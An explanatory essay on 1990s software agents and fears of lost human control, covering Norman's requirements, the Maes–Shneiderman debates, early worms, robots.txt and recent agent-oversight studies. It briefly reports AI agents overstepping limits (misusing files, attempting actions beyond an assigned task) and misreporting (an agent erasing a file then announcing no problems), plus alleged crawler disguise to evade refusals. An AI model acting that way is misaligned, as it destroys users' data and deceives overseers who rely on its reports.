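# Early fears about software agents and the loss of human control

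## What a software agent was in the 1990s

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user and decides some of the steps itself. Researchers had worked on such programs for years, but in the 1990s companies began promising the public agents that would sort mail, arrange meetings and search the new computer networks. Critics worried that agents would run amok, take control from users, expose private information and leave people alienated from their own machines. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist then at Apple, summarized these worries in a short article in July 1994.

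Jennings and Wooldridge (1996), in *Software Agents*, called agents probably the fastest growing area of information technology but admitted that the field had no common definition of one. Pattie Maes, who directed the Autonomous Agents group at the MIT Media Lab, loosely defined an agent as "a process that lives in the world of computers and networks" and can operate autonomously to fulfil a set of tasks (*Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, MIT News, 1995). Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, preferred a list of traits. Their ideal agent accepts a broad request and works out how to meet it, runs continuously, sometimes acts without a command and may even refuse one. They conceded that no program of the day had every trait. Under any of these definitions, a person leaves some decisions to the program, and most of the fears arose from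 this.

### Sorting mail, two ways

Delegation means handing a task to an agent instead of directing each step. The usual alternative was direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and sees each result at once. Most personal computers already worked this way, with icons to click and drag.

Suppose forty messages arrive overnight. With direct manipulation, the user drags the newsletter into one folder and the invoice into another, and deletes the rest. Each message visibly moves, so if the invoice lands in the wrong folder, the user can see the mistake and drag it back. The method is attractive because nothing happens to the mail until the user acts, but this also means the user has to repeat the work when another forty messages arrive the next day.

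Maes's group built an agent for the same job, Maxims, which ran alongside the mail program Eudora. According to MIT News, Maxims recorded what the user did with incoming messages and looked for patterns, such as a sender whose mail the user always read first. Once trained, it used an extra column to recommend an action for each message, such as archiving or forwarding it. A user who came to trust these recommendations could stop checking them. That would save effort but also introduce a new kind of mistake, because a message the agent wrongly archived might sit unread for a week before anyone noticed.

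As a middle option, users could write their own sorting rules, which commercial programs already allowed. But Maes argued that these rules were only as good as the user's programming skill.

### Why agents seemed necessary

The case for delegating tasks to software rested largely on the growth of computer networks. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, a network database listed about 200 host computers in 1982 and more than 60,000 by early 1989. In May 1995 Etzioni and Weld cited an estimate that more than 30 million people had access to the Internet. Many of the new users had no training, and Maes thought the existing interface would fail them. In her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, excerpted at length in Brandeis University's lecture notes *Agents*, she objected that direct manipulation makes the user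 start every task and monitor every event. She proposed complementing it with "indirect management", in which either the person or the program can start a task.

Alan Kay, who had helped invent the windows-and-icons interface and was by then at Apple, made a similar point about search. He wrote that nobody wants to spend hours looking through hundreds of networks. Nicholas Negroponte, the Media Lab's founder, compared filing his mail to making his bed, which he could do but was delighted to leave to somebody else. Etzioni and Weld quote both men with approval, though they thought direct manipulation was handy for small jobs like printing a file.

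Companies liked the idea too. Apple had presented it in 1987 in *Knowledge Navigator*, a film about an imaginary computer whose on-screen assistant handled a professor's calls and research. General Magic, a firm founded by Apple veterans, designed a programming language for agents that would travel across networks. In 1995 Microsoft released Bob, a home interface with cartoon helpers. Etzioni and Weld predicted that Bob would fail as the talking car had, and Microsoft soon dropped it. In July 1994 *Communications of the ACM*, a leading magazine for computer scientists, ran a special issue on agents. It included the articles by Maes and Norman and a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

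### Learners, softbots, travellers and crawlers

The word "agent" covered very different kinds of program. Maxims was a learning agent. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes (1993) described three ways for such a program to improve: copying what the user does, taking correction when it acts wrongly, and training on hypothetical examples from the user. Her 1994 article added a fourth, advice from other users' agents. The method requires tasks that people repeat often and that each person does differently, such as handling mail and scheduling meetings. According to Elon University's archive of early predictions about the Internet, Maes told *Wired* in 1995 that she expected her mail agent to become a product within about two years.

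A softbot, short for software robot, is an agent that acts by issuing commands to an operating system or network. Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld's group at the University of Washington built the best-known one. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) illustrates how it works with a request to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. The user fills in a form, which the softbot translates into a logical statement of the goal, roughly "every memo about the budget that does not contain the word 'draft' has reached this person". It then runs a standard directory command to list the Mitchells at the university. If there are several, it asks the user to choose.

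The softbot does the rest by planning. It has a description of each available command, which states what must be true before the command can run and what will be true afterwards, and it searches for a chain of commands that achieves the goal. If a command needs information that the softbot lacks, finding that information becomes another goal. If a step fails, the softbot backs up and tries a different chain. The user never sees or approves the chain. Etzioni and Weld knew that this was the risky part, because a softbot told to bring disk use below 90 per cent could do so by deleting irreplaceable files.

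General Magic pursued a different kind of agent, the mobile agent, a program that moves between computers and runs on machines its owner does not control. Its language, Telescript, existed in 1995, but the agents mostly did not. Etzioni and Weld classed the claim that General Magic's agents were already roaming the Internet as "fiction", and noted that every computer an agent visited would need special software that few had installed. They also doubted that agents needed to travel. A softbot could already reach distant machines by sending them commands, and a program that carried its user's goals and preferences onto a stranger's computer might reveal them. General Magic built limits into Telescript to address the hazards of visiting programs.

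The agents in wide use were more mundane. A web robot, or crawler, fetches a page, then every page it links to, and so on. Search services such as Lycos and WebCrawler used robots to build their indexes. Martijn Koster, a web developer at the British firm Nexor who became the robots' unofficial registrar, disliked popular names such as "spider" and "wanderer" because they suggest that a robot moves between computers. *Robots in the Web* (Koster, 1995) pointed out that it stays on one computer and sends requests to others. This made a robot technically much simpler than a mobile agent, but it also meant that a badly written one caused problems for people who had never asked for it.

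### Programs that had already run amok

In John Brunner's science fiction novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a "tapeworm" program runs amok, spreading through a network, and nobody can kill it. By the time Norman wrote, two real programs had also escaped their makers' control.

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes the first worm. Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 networked computers stood idle at night. They wanted to use these idle machines, and took the name "worm" from Brunner. Their worm was a single computation spread over several machines, with a "segment" on each. A segment queried one machine after another until it found an idle one, then had that machine restart and load a copy of the worm. The segments exchanged regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and found another machine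 to replace it.

One night the researchers left a small worm running as a test. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed, some of them behind locked doors. When they restarted a machine, it ran briefly before the worm took it over and it crashed again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines. That would have made each new segment crash on starting, leaving the worm short of a segment and searching for another machine. If they were right, the crashes spread because the worm was designed to keep itself running by replacing lost segments.

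The researchers could stop the worm only because they had vaguely feared something like this and had built in an emergency signal, a special packet that made every segment halt whatever it was doing. They sent it from a separate program, and the worm stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. The worm destroyed no files, because the researchers had deliberately left out the code it needed to write to a disk. Afterwards they added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down a worm that outgrew its limits. Later worms ran without trouble, one for over a month.

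Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the Internet on 2 November 1988 to show how weak the network's security was. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal ruling in his criminal case, describes what went wrong. Morris wanted the worm to spread quietly, so he had it check whether a machine already had a copy before copying itself. He realized that other programmers could stop the worm by faking a "yes", so he made it copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often the worm would query the same machine, and copies piled up until computers slowed to a halt or crashed.

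Morris saw within hours that the worm was spreading too fast. He and a friend at Harvard eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. According to GAO, the worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 machines, or perhaps a tenth of the Internet. Most sites were clean again after two days, and the worm apparently did no permanent damage, though GAO's auditors thought a few changes to the code could have made it far more destructive. The clean-up cost individual sites from $200 to more than $53,000. Morris got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

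Both worms followed simple rules, and the trouble came from a failure or a rate of spread that their designers had not foreseen. They are imperfect precedents for a mail agent, which works for one person on one machine, and Morris was also breaking into other people's computers. But they do show why it matters how a program can be stopped. The Xerox team had a way to stop its worm that worked independently of the worm itself. Morris had designed his program to be hard to kill, and the only remedy he could offer had to travel over the network that the program was overloading.

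People who wrote web robots for useful purposes faced a milder version of the problem. In the week that Koster wrote his 1995 paper, a robot crashed his server by sending it 170 requests in a row. Other robots got stuck in endless sites, where a script answered each request with a page that linked one level further down. *Hey, I know, I'll write a WWW-exploring robot! Why not?*, an entry in an early web FAQ, warned that a careless robot could disable a server this way within minutes. Some robots also triggered scripts with side effects, such as registering a vote, just by following a link.

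In *Important*, a message to the web developers' mailing list on 25 February, Koster (1994) proposed that site owners should be able to tell robots where they were welcome. By 30 June most robot authors on a specialist list had agreed on the details, which *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (The Web Robots Pages, 1994) records. The owner puts a plain text file, robots.txt, at a fixed address on the site. The file names a robot, or uses an asterisk to mean all of them, and lists the parts of the site to avoid. A well-behaved robot reads the file first and keeps out of those parts, but the standard states that the rule is "not enforced by anybody".

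That was enough for a while. Few people wrote robots, they knew one another, and Koster kept a public list of their robots. By 1995 he reported fewer incidents. He worried much more about giving robots to ordinary users, because he expected some to misuse them "through ignorance or arrogance", and he helped persuade several developers to cancel releases.

The rule outlived that small circle. Illyes (2024), in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, writes that it served as an informal standard for more than 20 years, and a draft by Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2021), *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, later became a proposed Internet standard. Many site owners now use the file to refuse crawlers that gather material for AI systems, but it works less well against these. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search firm, of disguising its crawlers to get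 around such refusals, which Perplexity disputed. Compliance is still voluntary in 2026, so an owner who wants to be sure of keeping a crawler out has to block it at the server.

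## Norman's case that agents are acceptable if people can see, limit and undo their actions

Koster's rule protected website owners from other people's robots. Norman (1994), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, was more concerned about the people who would use agents. He predicted that the main difficulties would be social rather than technical. Factories and aircraft had relied on automatic controls for decades, but agents would take over everyday human tasks, communicate in human-like ways and perhaps form their own goals. Jeffrey Bradshaw reprinted the article in his 1997 book *Software Agents*.

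Norman listed six concerns. Designers would have to make people feel in control of their computers, prevent runaway computation, protect privacy, give users accurate expectations, find a good way for people and agents to interact, and hide an agent's complexity while revealing what it was doing.

Norman began with the feeling of control. Household appliances already intimidated people, and he wondered how they would cope once a program chose what they read, ranked their mail and answered it for them. Safety was part of the same concern, since an agent might harm its owner's health or finances, or enter the computer from outside without the owner knowing. Privacy was also part of it, but he discussed it separately because its technical and social implications were different, and gave the example of agents hidden in mail.

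One problem of interaction was how to tell an agent what to do. Maes wanted agents to learn by watching users, while others wanted users to demonstrate a task or write simple programs. Norman found none of these methods satisfactory. Arranging a meeting or a payment depends on events that the agent does not control, and professional programmers already knew that such tasks were hard to program.

### Two conditions for acceptance

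Norman thought that people would accept agents on two conditions, one technical and one social. The design had to guarantee that everything was in fact under control, and users had to feel reassured that it was. A person may feel more or less in control than they really are. For example, a user could be frightened by a perfectly safe agent or reassured by one that is deleting the wrong files.

Norman wanted to reassure people by giving them an accurate "conceptual model", a mental picture of what the agent does, rather than soothing messages. He thought users should always be able to trace the sequence of an agent's actions and undo any they think unjustified. They should also know that it will keep private matters private and ask before it does anything expensive or unwanted.

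Suppose a mail agent wrongly archives an invoice. A record of its actions would let the user find the message, and an undo command would put it back. If the agent had instead paid a fraudulent invoice, the record would only show where the money went, so the user would need a chance to refuse the payment beforehand.

Norman called the technical condition difficult. About the social one he was blunter and admitted that nobody yet knew how to meet it.

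### Lessons from cockpits

Norman's caution came from experience with older machines. Drivers took decades to accept the automatic choke and the automatic transmission. Airliners could already take off, navigate and fly themselves, but Norman would not have boarded one without pilots. Pilots had complained for years of feeling "out of the loop". The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted Mel Hoagland, a United Airlines captain who led a pilots' association task force on automation, asking how far out of the loop pilots could safely get.

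*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) examined what happens when people get too far out of the control loop. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. The crew had too little time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

Norman blamed a lack of feedback to the crew rather than automation itself. If a human first officer had been flying, he argued, the officer would probably have remarked that the plane needed more and more correction. The autopilot gave no such warning. He saw the same problem in a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that did not involve automation. The captain was incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack, but he so rarely answered his first officer that his silence seemed normal.

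Even visible feedback may go unnoticed. An autopilot moves the same control wheel that the pilots use, so the crew can in principle see it compensating. But when another plane leaked fuel from one wing, nobody noticed the turned wheel until the second officer spotted an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator. The second officer missed the wheel again, although he had read the accident report. A record of an agent's actions likewise helps only if the user notices the entry that matters.

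Norman expected agents to be harder to manage than a cockpit in one respect. Different people would write them, often unaware of one another's work, so the agents were bound to conflict. For example, one agent might accept a meeting at a time another had set aside for travel.

### How much users would want to know

In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman predicted that users would at first want to know everything an agent did, and that it would have to keep them informed with graphics, sounds and messages. Once they trusted it, full reports would annoy them, so they should be able to reduce the reporting. He thought they would still want access to a complete record, just as people like being able to check their bank statements although they seldom find a mistake.

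Pilots do seem to become more comfortable in this way. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, surveyed people who flew Boeing 757s and 767s and found that comfort with automation grew with experience. Users of today's agents apparently become more comfortable too. About a third of the software practitioners surveyed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Let the Agent Do It* said they had become less careful about permission requests.

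But people may relax their supervision too soon. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman recalled his earlier argument that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete, because its supervisors become complacent. If that applies to agents, users will stop reading the reports once errors are rare, and may then miss a serious one. The comparison with a bank statement is reassuring partly because a customer can often dispute a payment weeks later, but many of an agent's actions can't be reversed that late.

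### Faces and false promises

Norman also worried that people would expect too much of agents. Researchers were promising more than they could deliver, and people tend to see human qualities in anything that appears slightly intelligent. When a program recognizes spoken words, for instance, people assume it understands the language.

Norman thought a human face would make people's expectations of agents even more unrealistic. He imagined an advertisement for "Helena, your friendly agent", whose expressions and voice would lead customers to expect human understanding. Some critics considered such characters immoral. Norman disagreed, as long as nobody was deceiving the customer, but he advised companies to offer an alternative to people who disliked the characters.

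*Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, a chapter in Bradshaw's book by the Apple designer Thomas Erickson, suggests how little it takes to raise such expectations. It describes tests of an encyclopedia of early American history in which guides, shown as icons of stock characters such as a settler, an inventor and a preacher, recommended articles. One high-school student felt betrayed when the preacher led her to an article that seemed irrelevant. When a bug made another student's guide disappear, he concluded that it was angry with him and asked whether it would come back if he took its next suggestion.

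Erickson acknowledged that these are anecdotes, but he also cited experiments by Clifford Nass's group at Stanford in which a human voice was enough to make people apply social rules to a computer. If a voice alone has this effect, leaving out the face would not be enough to keep expectations realistic.

### Undoing what the user did not do

Erickson thought that software that acts on its own would cause problems whether or not it looked like a character. His example was the lighting in an Apple building. One Saturday evening the energy management system turned off the lights on a man and his six-year-old daughter, and she asked him twice who had done it. After somebody switched the lights back on, she told him to make the computer turn them off again. He couldn't, so he told her, with some irony, that it would do so in a few minutes.

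Software of this kind notices an event, interprets it and responds, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. Erickson argued that its users need to understand what happened, change it if they dislike it and predict what will happen next. This makes Norman's undo requirement harder to meet. In an ordinary program, people undo something they have just done themselves, but if the program acted, they may not notice for some time and then may not know what to reverse. For example, someone looking for the control for the fourth-floor lights may find only a setting for a power subsystem.

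Erickson was also less confident than Norman that an accurate picture would help. His evidence came from DowQuest, a news search service that accepted questions in plain English. Users assumed it understood their questions, but it dropped the common words and ranked articles statistically. The first list usually included irrelevant articles, and some users gave up before they reached the most useful feature, a command to find more articles like a chosen one.

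Erickson thought that explaining the statistics would probably have been futile. One alternative he suggested was a "fictional" model that would set the right expectations without showing how the system really worked. That seems harmless in a search service, but it is riskier with an agent that can spend money or delete files, because users cannot rely on a fictional model to judge whether the agent is under control.

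### Feeling in control without having it

A designer might satisfy Norman's social condition while ignoring the technical one. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Illusion of Control* that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked.

Later evidence suggests that this trick is fairly weak. In a similar experiment, reported in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) gave 762 Americans a working slider, a fake one or none. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with roughly one point in the earlier work. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent.

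Working controls can give a misleading impression too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people to supervise a simulated assistant that attempted seven actions beyond its assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of these actions. Those who set rules in advance blocked only about 40 per cent, mostly because they told the assistant to ask for permission and then granted it. Both groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between them, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much each design blocked. The lower figure does not prove that participants had lost control, because some may have welcomed the extra actions, such as a call to confirm a flight.

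People can also cause a result without feeling that they did. When they do feel that they caused an event, they perceive it as closer in time to their action. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used this effect in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. By this measure, participants who instructed a computer felt that they had caused its first response but not the final outcome. When asked directly, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. A clear record might therefore help users recognize their part in what an agent did, even if the record did not give them the immediate feeling of having done it.

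### Whether the dangers were avoidable

Norman concluded that agents were here to stay. They could spare people tedious work and even make them smarter, but they could also bring social mischief, systems that run amok, lost privacy and further alienation from technology as people felt less in control. He wrote that designers could eliminate or minimize all of these problems, but only if they took them into account. He was expressing confidence more than demonstrating the point, given what he had admitted about the state of the art.

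Engineers have since developed some of the safeguards Norman listed. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files and proposed remedies close to his: show the effects of each command, make changes reversible and control access to sensitive files. They built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. The file system itself records the changes, so the record does not depend on the agent's honesty or awareness. In one of the 290 reports, an agent erased a file and immediately announced that no problems had occurred. Undo still has limits, since no file system can take back a password that an agent has leaked.

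Checking the record afterwards may also be too late to catch some mistakes. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a spreadsheet agent that lets users inspect and redirect each step. Its users took part in decisions as the agent made them and found errors that a review of the finished work would not have revealed. But taking part meant doing some of the work that the agent was supposed to save them.

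## Maes and Shneiderman on whether to delegate or keep direct control

In early 1997 Pattie Maes and Ben Shneiderman held two public debates on how much control people should give up to save themselves work. Shneiderman headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland and had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates. Both researchers had built working systems by then, and knowing how those systems behaved makes much of the disagreement easier to understand.

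### How Maes's agents decided when to act

The mail and meeting agents in Maes's 1994 article used a method that she had developed with Robyn Kozierok, also at the Media Lab. The agent stored each action the user took, along with the situation in which the user took it. For mail, the situation included the sender, the words in the subject line and whether the user had already replied. According to Kozierok and Maes's *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (1992), the meeting agent recorded 32 features of each situation, covering the meeting itself, any meetings it clashed with and the user's schedule for that day and week.

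When a new invitation arrived, the agent measured its distance from each stored one and picked the five closest. The distance was a weighted sum of the differences between features, with weights taken from the user's record. If the user's response had usually depended on who sent the invitation, the sender had a large weight. Two senders counted as similar if the user tended to treat them the same way, so the agent needed no other information about either person.

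The five closest cases then voted. Each supported the action the user had taken at the time, and a case at distance *d* had a vote worth 1/*d*. The action with the highest total became the agent's prediction. Maes also gave a formula for how much confidence the agent should have in it:

$$\text{confidence} = \left(1 - \frac{d_p / n_p}{d_o / n_o}\right) \times \frac{n_p + n_o}{5}$$

Here *n<sub>p</sub>* is the number of close cases that support the predicted action, and *d<sub>p</sub>* is the distance to the nearest of them. The terms *n<sub>o</sub>* and *d<sub>o</sub>* are the same quantities for cases in which the user did something else. Cases beyond a fixed distance, 12 in the meeting agent, do not count.

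Suppose the head of a department invites the user to a meeting on Friday afternoon. The user accepted four of the five closest past invitations, at distances 2, 4, 5 and 8, and declined one at distance 6. Accepting scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/8, or about 1.08, and declining scores 1/6, or about 0.17. The agent therefore predicts that the user will accept, with a confidence of 1 − (2/4)/(6/1), or about 0.92.

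Suppose a colleague also sends an invitation. The user accepted three of the closest cases, at distances 4, 8 and 10, and declined two, at distances 5 and 10. Accepting still scores higher, at about 0.48 to 0.30, but the confidence is only 0.47.

The user set two thresholds that determined what the agent did next. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and added the action to a report that the user could read at any time. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the agent would accept the department head's invitation by itself but only suggest accepting the colleague's.

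A new agent would mostly ask the user. If it had only three cases within range for the department head, such as two acceptances at distances 2 and 4 and one refusal at 6, its confidence would drop to 0.5.

The confidence figure reflected how consistently the user had behaved in similar situations, but not how much harm a mistake would do. Users had to account for that through the thresholds. They could set a separate pair for each kind of action and require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. This precaution was sensible but coarse, because archiving a message is usually harmless, but the same threshold would apply to archiving an advertisement and a court summons.

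### Trust that grows with experience

Maes knew Shneiderman's objections well before the debates. In her 1993 paper, she agreed with him that users would probably feel a loss of control if an agent was sophisticated and autonomous from the start. She proposed starting with an agent that could do almost nothing. As it improved, the user would see its suggestions, learn when they were reliable and decide how much to delegate.

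The agent could also use its stored cases to justify a suggestion, by pointing to earlier situations in which the user had done the same thing. When it got a meeting wrong, it asked whether it had misjudged the importance of a person or topic, and adjusted its ratings accordingly. A small cartoon face in the corner of the screen showed whether the agent was watching, unsure, making a suggestion or acting on its own.

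For the early tests, Kozierok and Maes invented a professor, her director and six students, partly modelled on real colleagues. They made up several months of meeting requests for these people and wrote the responses each would give. All seven agents they tested learned to make mostly correct predictions. The agents' confidence was high for most correct predictions and stayed low for almost all wrong ones, so a well-chosen do-it threshold would have prevented most mistakes.

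That is good evidence for the formula, at least with consistent users, but much weaker evidence about trust, because an invented user cannot become careless or lose patience. Maes expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the agents down, and her group was only beginning to test the meeting agent in its own office.

### Why Maes thought people would have to delegate

In 1997 Maes repeated her argument that the existing interface would fail untrained users, who could not even program a video recorder. She added that computers themselves had changed. Twenty years earlier, a computer held a limited number of files, which stayed where their owner had put them. Now the screen gave access to a network that other people were constantly changing, and people had more and more to keep track of. She argued that past a certain workload, a person has no choice but to delegate, as professors already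 did with students and assistants.

Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997), in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, set out both sides' positions for the second debate. In her statement, Maes predicted that agents would bring a "social revolution" in which almost anyone would have the kind of support staff that only a privileged few enjoyed.

Overload is a good reason to want help, but a better tool, which was Shneiderman's answer, might help just as much as an agent.

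Maes's most ambitious example was Kasbah, an online marketplace in which agents haggled over second-hand goods. In the debate, she described telling an agent to sell a U2 album within two months. It should ask for $12 at first, go no lower than $9, and keep the price high until near the end. In *Kasbah*, Chavez and Maes describe three curves along which the price could fall. On a straight line, the agent would be asking for $10.50 after one month. On a simple cubic curve, which falls slowly at first, it would still be asking for about $11.60. The owner could change the prices or the deadline at any time and could require the agent to get approval before closing a deal.

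Kasbah limited the damage differently from the mail agent. The agent could not sell the album for less than $9, however badly it bargained, so the owner did not have to trust its judgement much.

Users disagreed about how clever these agents should be. In a first test with playing cards and play money, they were disappointed when agents did "dumb" things that no human would, such as accepting an offer when a better one was available. Many also wanted the agent to choose the starting price. But later tests suggested that people were uncomfortable leaving a sale to an agent whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* that they simplified the agents as a result.

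They tested these simpler agents with 171 people at a Media Lab symposium in October 1996. Each person received three objects and 50 units of play money. Anyone with enough play money at the end of the day could exchange it for wine. In six hours the participants created 625 agents, and 510 of these made deals.

The participants enjoyed it, but they did not leave the agents alone. On average, each participant changed or deleted agents 6.5 times, and some skipped talks to follow every move. Some also bought more than they could pay for. Each agent had its own price limit, but the system did not cap the combined spending of an owner's agents.

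Chavez and colleagues concluded that users' trust, more than AI technology, limited how sophisticated a trading agent could be. They wrote that people would widely accept such agents only if the agents' behaviour was easy to understand and control. This conclusion came from Maes's own laboratory and is close to what Shneiderman had been arguing.

Today's agents bargain far more freely. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold for the company's employees in a one-week office marketplace. According to Practical Ecommerce, agents using the stronger model, Opus, earned sellers $2.68 more per transaction and saved buyers $2.45, when the median price was about $12. A Kasbah user could have sketched the agent's asking price on paper in advance, but nobody can do that for a language model negotiating in ordinary English. The agents that get these better deals are therefore also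 harder to predict.

### Shneiderman's case for predictable software

Shneiderman wanted users to understand what was on the screen, predict what their actions would do and feel able to take responsibility for the results. Shneiderman's *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* explains how direct manipulation helps with this. Users see the results of an action at once, so they can tell whether it is helping and change course if it is not. They are less anxious about trying an action because they can reverse it. They also start every action themselves, so they gain confidence as they learn what the system will do.

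Software that adapts itself can unsettle users, even if it is usually right. When a menu rearranges itself, the user has to stop and work out what happened. They may not know how to restore the old arrangement, and they may worry about the next change. The software could ask permission first, but Shneiderman thought the interruptions would annoy users and break their concentration. He believed that even occasional surprises put people off.

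Shneiderman's evidence was mostly informal. He cited pilots who switched off automatic systems and people who did not believe they could set a video recorder properly. Maes had used the video recorder to argue the opposite, that untrained people needed something to operate such machines for them. The example shows that people struggle with bad controls, but not whether the remedy is better controls or an agent.

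Shneiderman proposed to reduce overload by showing people more at once. Most screens displayed a few dozen icons, and he thought they could display 4,000 or more items if designers arranged them well. His laboratory's FilmFinder plotted some 1,500 films as coloured dots, by year and popularity. Users could move a slider to remove films that were too long, or press a button to see only one type, such as drama. The display changed within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films were left, their titles appeared.

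Shneiderman also showed the audience a chart of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland, which plotted their ages against the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases had taken much longer. The researchers first took some yellow lines on the chart for a bug. When they clicked on them, they found that police had brought in a group of youths from one county on the same day, all for drug possession. Shneiderman doubted that anybody could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern.

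Shneiderman's best argument against relying on agents that learn a user's interests is probably that they look for more of what the user has wanted before, while a display can show something the user would not have thought to ask for. But a display helps only when the information fits on it. Maes replied that Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organized data, whereas hers were ordinary people using the web, which was too disorderly to show visually.

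For repetitive work, Shneiderman wanted people to record and replay their own steps. He called it embarrassing that, after 15 years of graphical interfaces, there were still no good tools for this. Users would specify a task by pointing and clicking instead of leaving a program to infer it, and they could stop it partway or undo any damage. Other settings could go in control panels. His model was a car's cruise control, which does part of the driving at a speed the driver has chosen.

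### Why responsibility was central

Shneiderman told the first audience that responsibility would be the central issue. He complained that agent advocates usually avoided saying who would be to blame for a failure and rarely gave users a way to monitor the agent. By contrast, designers of financial, medical and military systems provided detailed feedback because operators had to answer for what they did.

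Shneiderman objected to the vocabulary of "intelligent, autonomous agents" because he wanted to make clear that a programmer or an operator was always the cause of a computer's failures. Newspapers already wrote as if the computers themselves were responsible. He also thought that people wanted to feel they had done a job themselves.

An incident at the second debate showed how hard it can be to assign blame, even for a simple device. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was using it to photograph the event, and almost all his pictures were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera. He thought Wexelblat might accept some as the user, and the manufacturer might accept some for failing to provide proper feedback.

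### What the debates settled

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes denied that agents were an alternative to direct manipulation. She said that an agent operated the same software as its user, so the user still needed a good interface and had to be able to bypass the agent. She imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films that the viewer might like.

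Unlike Shneiderman, Maes thought that even a perfect interface would not be enough. If her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she still would not repair it, because she did not want to. She would tell a mechanic what needed fixing and leave the details to him, provided he did a reasonable job and saved her time. She thought this meant giving up some control, but far from all of it. She answered the writer and computer scientist Jaron Lanier's charge that agents make users dumb by accepting that she would never learn about cars.

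The comparison works best when the customer can judge the result. A driver soon notices if the engine still does not start. Someone whose agent filters the news sees only what the agent has selected, and would have to repeat the search to find out what the agent missed. This makes it harder to know when a filtering agent deserves more trust.

An audience member asked how either approach would work in hospitals and cockpits, given how often people make mistakes. Maes said she had avoided such uses because she thought it would be very hard to build an agent that was always right. She worked instead on tasks where a mistake, such as recommending an uninteresting web page, did little harm. Shneiderman thought that operators in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed. If they are unsure what an automatic system will do, they are likely to switch it off, even when it could have helped.

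Maes's position is much easier to defend when agents are restricted to tasks where mistakes do little harm, because people can then safely learn from experience how far to trust an agent. The restriction also means that the debates offered little support for giving agents important work. Her own examples were already close to such work, since a mail agent can mishandle an urgent message and Kasbah was eventually meant to handle real money.

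Shneiderman conceded "half a point" about software that adapts. He now said that the interface had to be predictable, but that the processes "below the table" could adapt as long as users still got what they expected. A driver turns the key and the car starts, whatever the engine's computer does about temperature and fuel. A computer may scatter a file across a disk, but the user can still find it under the same name.

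Shneiderman put Firefly in this category. Firefly was a website from Maes's company that recommended films and music by comparing users' tastes. He praised it as a lovely piece of direct manipulation and joked that he could not find any agents on it. Maes replied that an agent was tracking users' preferences and making suggestions, and she agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible.

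Recommendations may not belong beneath the table, though. A file is the same wherever the disk stores it, but a change in Firefly's calculations would change which films people heard about. A user could understand every button on the page and still not know why Firefly recommended one film and not another.

Another questioner suggested to Shneiderman that once he allowed any unexpected behaviour, he was on a slippery slope towards agents. Shneiderman said he favoured automation that made users more productive while preserving their sense of control and their responsibility. He admitted he was sort of avoiding the question because he did not want to adopt the questioner's language.

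Maes and Shneiderman came closest to agreement on who should be responsible for an agent's actions. In 1995, in the *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, Maes predicted that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something its user did not want. In 1997 she said that users should take responsibility for their agents, since the software was running on their behalf. She did not see why this was more of a problem for agents than for other software.

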